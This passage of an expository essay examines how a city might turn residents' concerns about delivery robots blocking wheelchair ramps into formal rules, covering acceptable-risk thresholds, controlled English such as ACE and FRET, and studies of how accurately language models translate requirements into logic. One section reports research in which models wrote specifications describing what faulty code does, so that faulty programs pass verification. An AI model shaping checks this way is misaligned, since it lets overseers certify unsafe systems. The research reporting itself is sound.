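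The "4,000 times" in the title has a similar weakness. Aviation kills about 150 people a year, and 4,000 times that is 600,000, which Noetel converts to five crashed Dreamliners every day. The 600,000 is an average over possible futures. In most of them no AI catastrophe happens, and in a few an enormous number of people die at once. The question about slopes from the F-N chart is whether this pattern is as bad as steady daily crashes with the same average toll, and the comparison with airliners assumes that it is.

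I think the delay question is the best of the three because people have to weigh the lower risk against the delay. Adding a second group that chooses between 5% and 0.05% would improve it by showing whether the extra factor of ten changes people's answers.

Experts would not necessarily be better at producing a number. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a panel drawn from 272 experts put 18 of 24 AI risks above a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. The forecasters whom Noetel cites put catastrophic AI risk at between 2% and 12% by 2100. The gap is partly due to definitions, since the panel counted more than a million deaths as a catastrophe, but also a loss of more than $100 billion. According to the panel's study, 10% is unacceptable under most frameworks for governing risk. The line in the middle column above allows an accident with a million deaths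 once in 100 million years, and a 10% chance in five years is about 2 million times more frequent. That line was meant for a single chemical plant, but I can't think of an adjustment that would account for so large a difference.

### Let people choose and let experts calculate

If people can compare risks well but struggle to name small probabilities, they could choose between worked examples, and experts could calculate p from their choice. For a city with 3,000 wheelchair users, the panel might see the following examples.

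| | Robots may wait on ramps | Robots wait back from ramps | Robots never use ramps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked ramps in the city each year | 3,000 | 300 | 0 |
| How often one wheelchair user meets one | once a year | once in 10 years | never |
| Expected deaths in the city over 10 years | 30 | 3 | 0 |
| Typical delivery time | 20 minutes | 25 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Homes the robots can reach | all | all | a third |

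If the panel picks the middle option, it has rejected a failure rate of 1 in 500 and accepted 1 in 5,000, without anyone having to think about 2 in 10 million. A couple more options in between would narrow the range, and the engineer would put the result into the formula. If the panel objects to three deaths, it has reason to reconsider its own figure of 1 in 10,000.

I think this is the right approach, but somebody still has to estimate the numbers in the table, and the row on deaths rests entirely on the guess that one blocked ramp in 1,000 is fatal. If the true figure is one in 100, the panel has voted for 30 deaths while believing it was voting for three. For robots, a city could improve the guess with accident records. For advanced AI, *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) says that current methods often rely on selective testing and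 undocumented assumptions, and frequently make no serious attempt to cover the ways in which a system could cause harm. A table with numbers from such a method would look just as authoritative as one based on accident records. At the very least, it should give a range for each row, and the panel should check whether it would make the same choice at the worst end of each range.

Whoever draws up the table can influence the result, as with a panel's briefing. A delivery company would probably leave out the last column, or add a fourth with 30,000 blocked ramps to make 3,000 look moderate.

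It also matters whose choice counts. About 1% of residents bear the risk, but every resident can order a takeaway. A majority could vote for 20-minute deliveries without ill will, because the row about blocked ramps doesn't apply to them. The fairest arrangement I can see is for wheelchair users to choose first, from the whole table, and for the rest of the panel to need a stated reason for exceeding the limit those users chose.

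In *Perspectives on Risk Perceptions*, Cole and Withey (1981) reviewed the research on "socially acceptable" risk thresholds and doubted that anyone could identify one. They may well be right about a threshold for all of society and every kind of risk. A city that has to set p for one kind of robot and a few thousand people who need its ramps has a much smaller problem, and it can change p next year if the number turns out to be wrong.

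## Can restricted English stand between ordinary speech and logic?

Once the panel has picked its option from the table, an engineer still has to write the formula, and most of the panel can't read it. One old idea is to write the rule in English that residents can still read but that is restricted enough for a computer to translate each sentence into logic.

Restricted English is a kind of controlled natural language. *A Survey and Classification of Controlled Natural Languages* (Kuhn, 2015) defines this as a deliberately constructed language that keeps most of the natural properties of one ordinary language but restricts its vocabulary, grammar or meanings. The survey lists 100 based on English, the earliest from 1930.

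### How restriction removes ambiguity

Many early restricted forms of English had nothing to do with logic. In 1971 the machinery maker Caterpillar introduced Caterpillar Fundamental English so that mechanics around the world could read its service manuals without translation. It had 800 to 1,000 words with one meaning each ("right" was only the opposite of "left") and ten grammar rules, such as "Avoid long and complicated sentences". Caterpillar dropped it in 1982, partly because the company couldn't get its own writers to follow the rules.

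Ford has had more success with a language that software can check. Since 1990 its engineers have written assembly instructions in a fixed form, such as "OBTAIN ENGINE BLOCK HEATER ASSEMBLY FROM STOCK". A parser, a program that works out a sentence's grammatical structure, checks each instruction against the rules. Other software then lists the parts and calculates the labour time.

Attempto Controlled English (ACE), from the University of Zurich, can express much more than assembly instructions. *How Controlled English can Improve Semantic Wikis* (2009) explains that every ACE text has a single, well-defined formal meaning. Writers supply their own nouns and verbs, but words such as "every", "no" and "or" each have one fixed meaning, and the grammar accepts only certain sentence forms. An interpretation rule picks one reading where ordinary English would allow two.

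Attempto's *ACE 6.7 Interpretation Rules* gives the example "A customer enters a card with a code." In ACE, "with a code" always belongs to the verb, so it describes how the customer enters the card, not what is on it. By the same rule, "A robot waits for a woman in a wheelchair" would mean that the robot waits in a wheelchair. To say that the woman uses the wheelchair, the writer has to write "A robot waits for a woman who uses a wheelchair."

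Here is one way to write the ramp complaint in ACE, followed by its translation into logic:

No robot blocks a ramp that a wheelchair-user needs.

¬∃r ∃x ∃w ( robot(r) ∧ ramp(x) ∧ wheelchair-user(w) ∧ needs(w, x) ∧ blocks(r, x) )

The symbol ∃ means "there is", so the formula rules out any case where a robot r blocks a ramp x that a wheelchair user w needs. This settles two of the doubts about the original complaint, because the rule covers every ramp in the city and applies to each robot separately. But "needs" and "blocks" are still undefined, and the five-second limit is missing because this kind of logic has no built-in way to express time.

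Kuhn scores languages from 1 to 5 on precision, expressiveness, naturalness and simplicity. Simplicity depends on how many pages it would take to describe the language exactly. Ordinary English scores 1, 5, 5 and 1, and ACE scores 4, 3, 4 and 3. Single ACE sentences read naturally but longer texts don't, so a permit with 400 rules would be hard to read. Across his list, more precise languages tend to be less natural (correlation −0.67) and less expressive (−0.66), and no language that scores 5 for precision also scores 5 for naturalness. The scores are Kuhn's judgements, but a city choosing a language for its permits would face the same trade-off.

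### Sentences with slots

Engineers often use requirement templates, which are sentence patterns with slots to fill in and are simpler than a whole language. The best known are the EARS patterns (Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax), which Alistair Mavin and colleagues published in 2009. The keyword at the start of the sentence shows what kind of requirement it is. EARS does not translate its sentences into logic, so the formulas below are one engineer's possible translations.

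| EARS pattern | Ramp requirement | Possible formula |
|---|---|---|
| No keyword, for rules that always hold | The robots shall not stop on the ramp. | G ¬stopped |
| "When", for an event | When a wheelchair user arrives, the robots shall clear the ramp within five seconds. | G ( arrives → F≤5 ¬blocked ) |
| "While", for a state | While a wheelchair user is near, the robots shall keep the ramp clear. | G ( near → ¬blocked ) |
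| "If … then", for things that go wrong | If a robot breaks down on the ramp, then the company shall clear the ramp within ten minutes. | G ( broken → F≤600 ¬blocked ) |
| "Where", for an optional feature | Where a robot has a loudspeaker, it shall announce that it is leaving the ramp. | G ( leaving → announces ), for robots with loudspeakers |

The difference between "when" and "while" is easy to miss. Suppose a wheelchair user arrives and the ramp is clear, but two seconds later a robot rolls onto it and stays for an hour. The "when" rule holds, because the ramp was clear when she arrived and she doesn't arrive again. The "while" rule fails as soon as the robot is on the ramp.

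NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET) also has slots, but it produces the formula itself. The ramp rule in its language looks like this, with "&" for "and" and "!" for "not":

when near & blocked the robots shall within 5 seconds satisfy !blocked

| Slot | What it contains | Part of the ramp formula |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Nothing, so the rule applies at all times | G |
| Condition | when near & blocked | ( near ∧ blocked ) → |
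| Component | the robots | None |
| Timing | within 5 seconds | F≤5 |
| Response | satisfy !blocked | ¬blocked |

The component slot specifies who has to act, but the formula does not include that information. The rule is therefore still satisfied if a passer-by kicks the robot off the ramp at second four. Most residents would not count that as the robot giving way.

In 1999 Matthew Dwyer and colleagues reported that about 92% of the 555 formal specifications they had collected matched one of a small set of patterns, such as "this never happens" or "whenever this happens, that follows". The ramp rule fits the second pattern. The figure is encouraging, but the specifications came mostly from people who already worked with verification tools, and the collection could not include complaints that nobody had managed to turn into a specification.

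### What the slots can't hold

Fixing the creeping robot requires two timings, one for clearing the ramp and one for keeping it clear. FRET has one timing slot per sentence, so the engineer needs a second sentence:

when near & !blocked the robots shall until crossed satisfy !blocked

Together the two sentences rule out the creeping robot, but they create a new problem. If she changes her mind and goes home, "crossed" never becomes true and no robot may use that ramp again. The engineer would have to write "until crossed or gone".

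The slots also can't express a limit of 1 in 5,000 encounters unless somebody adds a slot for probability. Nor can they express "A wheelchair user should always be able to get out of the road", because that sentence is about what she could do, while linear temporal logic describes only what happens. A log showing that she stayed in the road for a minute doesn't show whether she had a way out.

Restricted English allows vague words because a slot accepts any name. For example, "The AI should help communities flourish together", from Anthropic's public consultation, becomes "the AI shall always satisfy flourishing", or G flourishing in temporal logic. The result is grammatical but gives a verifier nothing to measure.

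### Do non-specialists understand it?

Kuhn (2009), in *How to Evaluate Controlled Natural Languages*, tested ACE on 15 people who were not experts in representing knowledge formally. They saw four diagrams of small worlds in which, for example, some people helped others or bought presents. With almost no explanation of the language, they had five minutes per diagram to mark ten ACE sentences as true or false. They averaged 21 seconds per decision and were right 85% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

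For five of the 40 sentences, though, most people got it wrong. Kuhn expected four of these failures, and they show the main danger of restricted English. It looks like ordinary English, so readers give it the ordinary meaning.

- "Or": people often rejected a true sentence with "or" when "and" would have been more accurate. If a robot and a van both blocked the ramp, "A robot or a van blocked the ramp" is true in ACE, but it sounds wrong.
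- "Nothing but": people took "buys nothing but presents" to mean that somebody bought at least one present. In logic, a person who buys nothing at all also qualifies. A city that wrote "The robots give way to nothing but wheelchairs" would be allowing a robot that never gives way to anyone.
- "If" with a false condition: people without training in logic tend to reject such a sentence, although it counts as true.

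The last of these matters most for the ramp rule, whose condition is false most of the time. Suppose that over 300 days, a wheelchair user comes to a ramp on ten days and finds it blocked for too long on three of them. The rule held on 297 days, so the company can truthfully report 99% compliance, although compliance was only 70% on the days when somebody needed the ramp.

Kuhn points out that people make such mistakes with other languages too, including formal ones. Without the four special sentences, 92% of the decisions were correct.

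Kuhn's larger experiment, in *An Evaluation Framework for Controlled Natural Languages*, compared ACE with a formal notation. He recruited 64 students and graduates with no higher education in computer science or logic. The notation was a version of one designed to be readable, and it expressed "Every man buys a present" as "man SubTypeOf buys some present". Participants studied a short explanation of one language for up to 16 minutes, judged ten sentences against a diagram, and then did the same with the other language. Half started with ACE.

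Participants scored 91.4% with ACE and 86.3% with the formal notation, with "don't know" counted as half a correct answer. Learning and testing took them about 14 minutes with ACE and 18 with the notation, and they found ACE easier to understand. The gap in accuracy is only about one sentence in twenty. It was largest for sentences with words such as "every", "no" and "nothing but", where participants scored 95.3% with ACE and 81.3% with the notation. For sentences like "If X helps Y then Y helps X", the scores were nearly equal.

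"Nothing but" had caused trouble in the first experiment, but this time the group of sentences that included it got the best ACE score of any group. The explanation sheet may account for the difference. If so, a page explaining the unusual words could prevent much of the misreading, and a city could print one with every draft rule.

However, if errors are independent, a reader who understands 91.4% of sentences correctly has about a 41% chance of understanding all the rules in a set of ten. The participants were also students in their early twenties who were paid a little for each right answer, and none of the sentences involved time. Kuhn writes that his diagrams can't easily represent temporal logic, and that testing it may require asking people to match each rule with a paraphrase. He distrusts that method because somebody can misread the rule and the paraphrase in the same way.

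### Can they write it?

Smart homes provide some evidence on writing rules that involve time. Many people automate their homes with trigger-action rules, such as "If it starts raining, close the window." They usually want a property to hold, such as "The window should never be open while it is raining", and a set of rules can easily fail to ensure it. The rule above does nothing if somebody opens the window ten minutes after the rain starts.

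Zhang, He and colleagues built AutoTap, a system that lets novices state the property instead (*AutoTap: Synthesizing and Repairing Trigger Action Programs Using LTL Properties*, 2019). AutoTap translates the property into linear temporal logic, then writes trigger-action rules that satisfy it or repairs the person's existing rules. The researchers designed the system around the kinds of property that people in an initial study wanted to express. In a second study, according to the conference abstract, novices were significantly more likely to express some of the behaviours correctly with AutoTap, which suggests that templates don't help equally with everything.

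A later survey of 447 people on the recruitment site Prolific, *Towards Usable Security Analysis Tools for Trigger-Action Programming*, also found that people's success at writing smart-home policies varied considerably. It gives an example of two conflicting rules, where one locks a door and the other unlocks it on the same trigger, so the owner may believe that the door is locked when it isn't. Each rule is clear on its own, so someone reading them one at a time would probably miss the conflict. Restricted English has an advantage here because a solver can compare the rules' logical forms and report the conflict.

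People also disagree about what simple rules do. *Supporting Mental Model Accuracy* examines the distinction between event triggers and state triggers, which is the same distinction that separates "when" from "while" in the ramp rules. Its two user studies found that people interpreted these triggers inconsistently. A resident who approves "When a wheelchair user arrives…" may well mean "While a wheelchair user is near…"

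### A language model as the writer

Most residents will never learn a template, and since about 2023 they haven't really needed to, because a language model can rewrite a free-text complaint as a sentence in restricted English.

*PolicyGuard* (Malik, Singh and Azad, 2026) describes a four-step system for checking non-disclosure agreements against a company's own guidelines.

1. A language model turns each guideline into a "rule card", which contains an IF sentence in restricted English along with details such as the severity of a breach.
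2. The model "tightens" the card, so that the rule covers the problem behind the guideline and not just its wording.
3. The model translates the card into logic and writes a true/false question for each basic fact in the formula, for example whether the contract covers spoken information.
4. For each contract, a model answers the questions from the text, and a solver applies the formula to the answers.

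The researchers tested this on 95 guidelines and five real contracts, and the company's legal team supplied the correct answers. PolicyGuard agreed with the lawyers on 93.4% of the 475 decisions. GPT-4.1, the model PolicyGuard uses, scored 75.8% when it read the guideline and the contract and decided directly. Accuracy makes both methods look better than they are, because most guideline-contract pairs were compliant and a program that always answered "compliant" would have scored 86.5%. Averaged over the contracts, PolicyGuard caught about 81% of the breaches, and about 68% of its warnings were right.

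In the researchers' tests, restricted English by itself helped the model somewhat, but taking the final decision away from the model helped more. When GPT-4.1 decided directly from the tightened rule, it was right 82.0% of the time, compared with 76.1% from the original guideline and 84.4% from both. The full system, with its questions and solver, was right 93.4% of the time. It was also more consistent, getting 92.1% of decisions right in all ten repeated runs, against 69.1% for the model with the original guideline.

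The tightening step deserves some suspicion because it can change what a rule covers. In a worked example, the original card covered written information without a confidentiality marking and spoken information without written confirmation. The tightened card added contracts that explicitly waive marking, a case that a lawyer would probably accept but that the guideline's author hadn't written. If a model tightened the ramp complaint in the same way, it might extend the complaint to robots queuing beside the ramp, even though wheelchair users would welcome robots waiting there, or drop a case that it considered trivial. Malik and colleagues let legal experts inspect and edit every card, formula and question. Someone who uses the ramp should do the same for the ramp complaint.

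PolicyGuard uses a language model to translate the card into logic, so the model can still misinterpret the card. A system could instead have the model write FRET or ACE sentences and let the tool's own software translate them, which always gives the same formula for the same sentence. Any misinterpretation by the model would then be in the restricted sentence, which residents could read before anyone used it, rather than hidden in a formula, as it is when a model translates free text directly into logic. But residents would catch a mistake only if they understood the sentence to mean what the software takes it to mean.

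Beg, O'Donoghue and Monahan (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for Formal Software Requirements*, also plan an in-between format, but their reason is that software could convert it for several verification tools. It is a data format for machines, so it would not help a resident. In their first experiments, at least one author with formal methods expertise checked every specification the model wrote.

### Why not just use English?

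If models keep improving, people might give up on restricted languages and tell the machine what they want in ordinary language. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, has said, "The new programming language is called Human". Wagner, Rosensweig and Abend (2026), in *Position*, argue against replacing formal languages altogether, and their argument doesn't depend on today's models being weak.

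Their case is about the length of a description. Ordinary language is efficient because it leaves things out. "Make a bar chart of sales data" is enough if you don't care about the colours. A formal language always describes the result completely, so its cost stays the same however little you care about. Ordinary language gets longer as the demands get more specific, and it carries an overhead because it has to work for every subject, not just charts or ramps. They prove that there is a crossover point:

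σ* = H(Y) + R − Δ

Here H(Y) is the information needed to pick out one exact result, R is the padding the formal language adds, and Δ is the overhead of ordinary language, all in bits. Suppose H(Y) is 30, R is 5 and Δ is 15, so the crossover is at 20. A loose request that has to convey 10 bits takes at least 25 bits in English and 35 in the formal language, so English can be shorter. A strict request that has to convey 25 bits takes at least 40 in English, so the formal language, still at 35, is shorter.

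Safety requirements tend to be strict, so by this reasoning the final rule should be formal even if a perfect model helps to write it. But the theorem treats shorter as better, and a short formula is no use to a resident who can't read it. Wagner and colleagues accept that the effort of learning a formal language may raise the threshold, but they don't think it removes the crossover. They recommend hybrid systems that combine formal and natural language. Restricted English could be one, since it is a formal language with many extra words that make it readable.

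They also distinguish between details a speaker leaves out because she doesn't care about them and details she leaves out because she expects the listener to work them out. Ackerman probably wouldn't mind whether a robot left the ramp to the left or to the right, but she would mind a great deal if it took an hour. An empty slot looks the same in both cases, so the tool has to assume something. In FRET, an empty timing slot means "eventually", so if a resident leaves it blank because the answer seems obvious, the requirement allows the robot to take an hour.

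## How accurately do language models turn requirements into logic?

FRET always turns an empty timing slot into "eventually", so an engineer can learn to expect it. A language model that writes the formula directly from ordinary English fills many such gaps at once, and may fill them differently the next time. In tests published in 2026, models usually wrote formulas that a computer could read, but in several of the tests fewer than four in ten formulas had the correct meaning.

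### From a sentence to a formula

Suppose the residents have settled on this wording: "A robot must leave the ramp within five seconds when a wheelchair user is near, unless it has broken down. The company must remove a broken robot within ten minutes." A typical translation pipeline has six steps.

1. Split the text into separate claims. There are two here, one about the robots and one about the company.
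2. Name the measurable events. "Near" might mean that a wheelchair is within three metres of the ramp, "blocked" that any part of a robot is on it, and "broken" that the robot can't move by itself.
3. Draft a formula for each claim. The first could be G ( (near ∧ blocked) → F≤5 (¬blocked ∨ broken) ), where ∨ means "or".
4. Check the syntax. A parser rejects a formula with a missing bracket or an unknown symbol.
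5. Test the formula on example logs with known verdicts, such as one where the robot leaves after four seconds and one where it leaves after seven.
6. Repair it. The error message or the failed example goes back to the model, which writes a new version.

Language models do better with small pieces of a specification. *A Short Survey on Formalising Software Requirements with Large Language Models* (Beg, O'Donoghue and Monahan, 2025) found that tools were more reliable at writing single assertions about one point in a program than at writing complete contracts.

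*nl2spec* (Cosler, Hahn and colleagues, 2023) was an early tool built around the first three steps. It asked a language model for both the final formula and a list that paired each phrase of the requirement with a piece of logic. For the ramp, the list might pair "unless it has broken down" with "∨ broken". If that phrase is missing from the list, the user can see that the model has dropped it and add the pair before the model tries again.

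To test the tool, five experts wrote 36 sentences that they expected a model to find hard. One was "If b holds at some point, a has to hold somewhere beforehand." For a robot, that could mean checking for wheelchairs before it first drives onto a ramp. Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, translated 16 of the 36 correctly (44%) before anyone corrected it. When the researchers added four of the sentences to the prompt as worked examples, the score rose to 21. But those four stayed in the test, and Codex had previously failed on three of them, so they may account for three of the five extra successes.

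The lists themselves did help. Bloom, a weaker model, had failed on 11 sentences that Codex got right, but it solved four of them when given Codex's phrase-by-phrase translations.

General-purpose models have since overtaken Codex. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) gave six such models, including GPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, two worked examples and 15 requirements from real software documents. Like nl2spec, they asked each model which phrase goes with which piece of logic. After checking 450 formulas by hand, they concluded that the models are becoming viable assistants for human-supervised work. But with only 15 requirements, even a model that got them all right could have a true error rate of about 18%.

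Other researchers use software to help a smaller model. The software may let the model choose only symbols that could continue a legal formula, or show it similar requirements that have already been translated. In *LTLGuard* (2026), this kind of help raised the share of legal formulas produced by the small model Mistral-7B from 10% to 93%, and the share with the right meaning from 7% to about 39%.

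### What would make a formula right?

*Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines this with sets. ⟦ψ⟧ is the set of all behaviours that a formula ψ allows, and ⟦η⟧ is the set of all behaviours that the person who made the request η intends to allow. The symbol ⊆ means "is contained in".

- ψ is sound if ⟦ψ⟧ ⊆ ⟦η⟧, so everything it allows is intended.
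- ψ is complete if ⟦η⟧ ⊆ ⟦ψ⟧, so it allows everything intended.
- ψ is correct if it is both, which makes the two sets equal.

The first ramp formula is unsound because it allows a robot to stay on a ramp as long as it rolls off for half a second every five seconds. "No robot may ever touch a ramp" is sound but incomplete, because it forbids a robot from crossing an empty ramp at 3 a.m., which residents don't mind. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a formula that allows everything is complete and one that forbids everything is sound.

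(Some researchers use the words the other way round. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, a survey of this research, calls a specification sound if it doesn't reject correct behaviour, which Dai and colleagues would call complete.)

A solver can compare two written formulas, but it can't compare ψ with η, because only the person knows what they intend. In software testing, an oracle is a source of right answers, and Lahiri writes that there is "no oracle for specification correctness other than the user". A public rule has thousands of users, who may intend different things.

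Researchers therefore use substitutes, such as a formula written by an expert or a set of examples with known answers. Experts make mistakes too. Lahiri describes a specification that GPT-4 wrote for a program that finds the elements two lists share. It required every element of the result to appear in both lists, with no repeats. Expert reviewers rated it "strong", but an empty result always satisfies it. An automatic test found the gap by altering correct answers and checking whether the specification rejected the altered versions. A city could easily make the same mistake with the rule "Every incident in the company's monthly report must be a genuine blocked ramp", because the company can satisfy it by reporting nothing.

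### Compiling, passing tests and meaning the right thing

A formula compiles if a parser accepts it, and it passes the tests if it gives the known verdict on every example log. It has the right meaning if it would also give the right verdict on every other possible log.

For temporal logic, *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) describes a system that combines a neural network with a grammar and automatic repair. The researchers counted how many of its formulas compiled, how many could be satisfied without being trivially true, and how many were logically equivalent to a reference. The second measure is weaker than passing tests, because a formula can be satisfiable and nontrivial but unrelated to the request.

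Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked six models to write formal specifications for the 164 small programming tasks in the HumanEval benchmark (*How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*). The models wrote in Rocq, a language for machine-checked proofs. A specification succeeded if a model could prove that the specification accepted the right answers, on average 756 per task, and could not prove that it accepted any of ten wrong ones.

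*Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used 1,403 short C programs that people had written for programming contests, 903 of them faulty. For each program, the model saw the requirement and the code, but not whether the code was correct. It then wrote a specification for a verifier to check the program against. A faithful specification should make verification fail when the program is faulty. The table shows the results for the 903 faulty programs.

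| Study and model | Compiled | Passed a simple check | Closest measure of the right meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| *NeuroNL2LTL*, its own system | 93.7% | 86.2% could be satisfied and weren't trivially true | 27.8% were equivalent to the reference |
| Yang and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 78.0% | 61.0% accepted the first right answer | 28.0% passed every test |
| Wang and colleagues, GPT-5.5 | 80.5% | 76.9% made the faulty program fail | 26.0% were faithful to the requirement |

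The figures in the last column measure different things, so their similarity is a coincidence. The 28.0% partly reflects how well models write proofs. Yang and colleagues also wrote their own specifications for all 164 tasks and had experts review them, but Gemini could prove that these specifications accepted all the right answers for only 30.5% of the tasks. They conclude that a successful proof is good evidence about a specification, but a failed one is ambiguous. The 22% of Gemini's specifications that didn't compile are real failures, though, and the other models did worse. GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Opus passed every test on about 15% of tasks, and DeepSeek-V3.1 on 1.2%.

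Wang and colleagues' 26.0% for GPT-5.5 may also be too low. The model wrote elaborate specifications, and the automatic classifier couldn't judge about a third of the total. The researchers also switched off the models' thinking mode. But two other models, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-v4-pro, scored 24.6% and 24.3% even though far fewer of their specifications compiled, so GPT-5.5's main advantage was writing specifications that compiled.

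Specifications written by GPT-5.5 accepted 3.7% of the faulty programs, and those written by GPT-5.4-mini accepted 9.2%. In most of these cases, the model had described what the faulty code did instead of what the requirement asked for. For correct programs, specifications passed verification most often (22.7%) when the model saw only the code. Adding the requirement lowered the rate to 18.5%. By copying what a program does, a model can easily write a specification that the program passes.

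Repair can make this worse. Wang and colleagues had a second model judge each specification and decide whether to revise it. With GPT-5.5 on faulty programs, the share of faithful specifications peaked after one round of repair and then fell. So a city shouldn't let a model see the robot's software while it writes the ramp rule, and certainly shouldn't have it revise the rule until the robot passes. That could easily produce the formula that allows the robot to creep.

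On the related task of judging whether a program meets its requirement, GPT-5.5 accepted 87.5% of the correct programs and wrongly accepted 6.4% of the faulty ones when it reasoned in English. Even the best method using formal specifications verified only 33% of the correct programs. Asking a model in English may therefore be more useful for a quick check of whether a robot's software looks right, but it doesn't provide the proof that Dalrymple and colleagues want.

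Incomplete specifications can still be useful. According to Lahiri, conditions that language models wrote for the outputs of Java programs caught one in eight real bugs in a standard collection, including some that an older tool had missed.

### Four wrong ramp rules

Each of these formulas compiles, and each could look reasonable to somebody in a hurry.

| Mistake | What the model writes | What happens |
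|---|---|---|
| "Eventually" instead of "always" | F ( (near ∧ blocked) → F≤5 ¬blocked ) | One second with nobody near satisfies the rule for ever |
| Dropped exception | G ( (near ∧ blocked) → F≤5 ¬blocked ) | A robot with a dead battery breaks the rule, although the residents had excused it |
| Vacuous rule | G ( (on-ramp ∧ blocked) → F≤5 ¬blocked ) | A robot can stay on the ramp all day |
| Subtraction that stops at zero | 5 − wait ≥ 0 | A robot that makes her wait an hour passes |

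The rule is vacuous because it takes "needs the ramp" to mean "is on the ramp". A wheelchair and a robot don't fit on the ramp together, so its condition is never true and the rule never requires anything. The robot can keep the wheelchair user off the ramp and still satisfy the rule.

*FormalRx* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists the subtraction mistake among 28 types of error in translations of mathematics into Lean. Lean's natural numbers don't include negative numbers, so 3 − 5 is 0. If "wait" is 3,600 seconds, 5 − wait is also 0, so the formula 5 − wait ≥ 0 is true. The formula would work with ordinary integers.

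The dropped exception makes the rule too strict, while the other three errors make it too loose. People usually notice an over-strict rule because no real robot can satisfy it and the company will complain. When a rule is too loose, the robot gets certified, and nobody has a reason to recheck the rule until someone is stuck in the road.

### What automatic checks miss

**Vacuity checks.** A solver can check whether the left side of a rule can ever be true, and warn the engineer if it can't. This catches the vacuous ramp rule only if the world model includes the fact that a robot and a wheelchair don't both fit on the ramp. Without that fact, the solver treats "on-ramp" and "blocked" as independent variables that can both be true. A check for formulas that are always true would catch the subtraction mistake, but the rule with "eventually" would pass, because a robot could break it by blocking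 the ramp forever while someone waits forever. In *NeuroNL2LTL*, at least 58% of all outputs passed this kind of check and still didn't match the reference.

**Translating back.** A model can turn the formula back into English so that a person or another model can compare it with the original request. Wang, Huang and colleagues warn that the back-translation can hide errors in the formula. For example, a model trained on thousands of safety rules may well describe the rule with "eventually" as "The ramp must be clear within five seconds when a wheelchair user is near", because that is what such rules normally require. The English would then match the complaint even though the formula is still wrong.

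A stricter version turns the English back into a second formula and has a solver compare the two. Dai and colleagues found that this method accepted a specification for 52% of the tasks in LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems. The models produced a correct specification for only 13% of the tasks, so the method must have accepted many wrong specifications.

A program can ask a model to translate the same requirement 30 times, use a solver to group the equivalent translations, and choose the largest group. This works if mistakes are random, because wrong translations then differ from each other. But models often repeat the same mistake. Dai and colleagues asked Qwen3.6-Flash 30 times to specify a program that finds the last place in a list where a number is smaller than the one before it, or returns −1 if there is no such place. Five specifications were correct, but eight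 made the same mistake of accepting −1 for any list, so the method chose a wrong specification. A similar error in a robot's specification would let the robot report "nobody is waiting" even when someone is.

Translations also need to use the same name for the same thing. If one formula calls an event "blocked" and another calls it "robot_on_ramp", a solver treats the two as unrelated. *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026) had this problem with a logic that can express what people are able to achieve, such as getting out of the road, and used another language model to judge whether two formulas meant the same. It is harder to notice when two formulas use the same name for different things. If "near" means three metres in one formula and "visible to the camera" in the other, a solver will report that they agree.

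### Writing the rule in two invented languages

To make shared mistakes rarer, Dai and colleagues have the model write each specification in two languages that their software generates for the task. The software collects ten first attempts and cuts them into fragments, which become the vocabulary. It cuts them in different places for each language, so each attempt is structured differently in the two.

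For the ramp rule, one language might have a single phrase for "if a wheelchair user is near and the ramp is blocked, then …", while the other might have separate words for "if … then", "near" and "blocked". The model writes ten specifications in each language, and the software accepts a specification only if a solver proves it equivalent to one in the other language. The model can't reuse the structure of its first version in the second, so it is less likely to repeat a mistake. Dai and colleagues call the languages contrapuntal, after the musical technique of combining independent melodies.

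On LiveCodeBench, about half of the specifications that this method accepted from GPT-5.4 mini were correct, compared with about a quarter of those chosen by voting. With Qwen3.6-Flash in thinking mode, about two-thirds were correct, compared with roughly 60% for voting. A specification counted as correct if it passed all the tests, so some of those counted as correct may still be wrong.

The method usually gives no answer. It gave one for 30% of the tasks in an extended version of HumanEval and 9% of those in LiveCodeBench, or only about 15 tasks. Voting gave answers for 73% and 49%, respectively. For safety, withholding an answer is a strength, because people can deal with a requirement marked as unresolved, whereas a wrong specification goes on to the verifier.

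Shared mistakes became less common with the invented languages but did not disappear. Two wrong specifications for the same LiveCodeBench task had the same meaning 10.1% of the time when the model wrote them in the ordinary way, and 5.7% of the time when it used the invented languages. On HumanEval the drop was smaller, from 25.2% to 21.9%. The software accepted wrong specifications mostly when none of the first attempts had been correct. If a model always takes "block" to mean "stand on", using different languages will not make it write a rule against robots queuing beside the ramp.

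Disagreement between the languages can reveal cases that a requirement leaves open, though. One task asked whether a word, or any rotation of it, appears inside a second word, but didn't say what to do if the second word is empty. For that case, eight of the ten specifications in one language gave "no", while all ten in the other gave "yes". Voting among ordinary translations had simply produced "yes". Since both answers are reasonable, a city could ask residents which they want when this kind of disagreement arises.

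### Do these results apply to complaints from the public?

In most of these tests, every input has one right answer that someone has already written down. Wang, Chen and colleagues note that contest problems are usually more detailed and less ambiguous than industrial requirements. According to Lahiri, research so far has mostly covered self-contained functions, while real software has side effects and many things happening at once. Yang and colleagues even included a working program in the prompt, which nobody has for a concern like "The delivery robots should never block the ramp."

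Complaints should be easier to translate in one respect, the complexity of the formula. *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026) tested models on 1,475 temporal logic formulas. Without worked examples, success fell with longer formulas, more deeply nested time operators and longer English. The ramp rule is short, with one "eventually" inside one "always". The hard part is deciding what "near", "block" and "needs" mean, which these benchmarks hardly test because their events have clear names such as a and b.

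In *Policy-as-Logic for Robust Reasoning over Rules*, Nair, Lipka and Daly (2026) tested rules written for people. Claude Opus 4.7 translated each policy into logic once. Other models then extracted the facts from individual cases, and a solver applied the rules.

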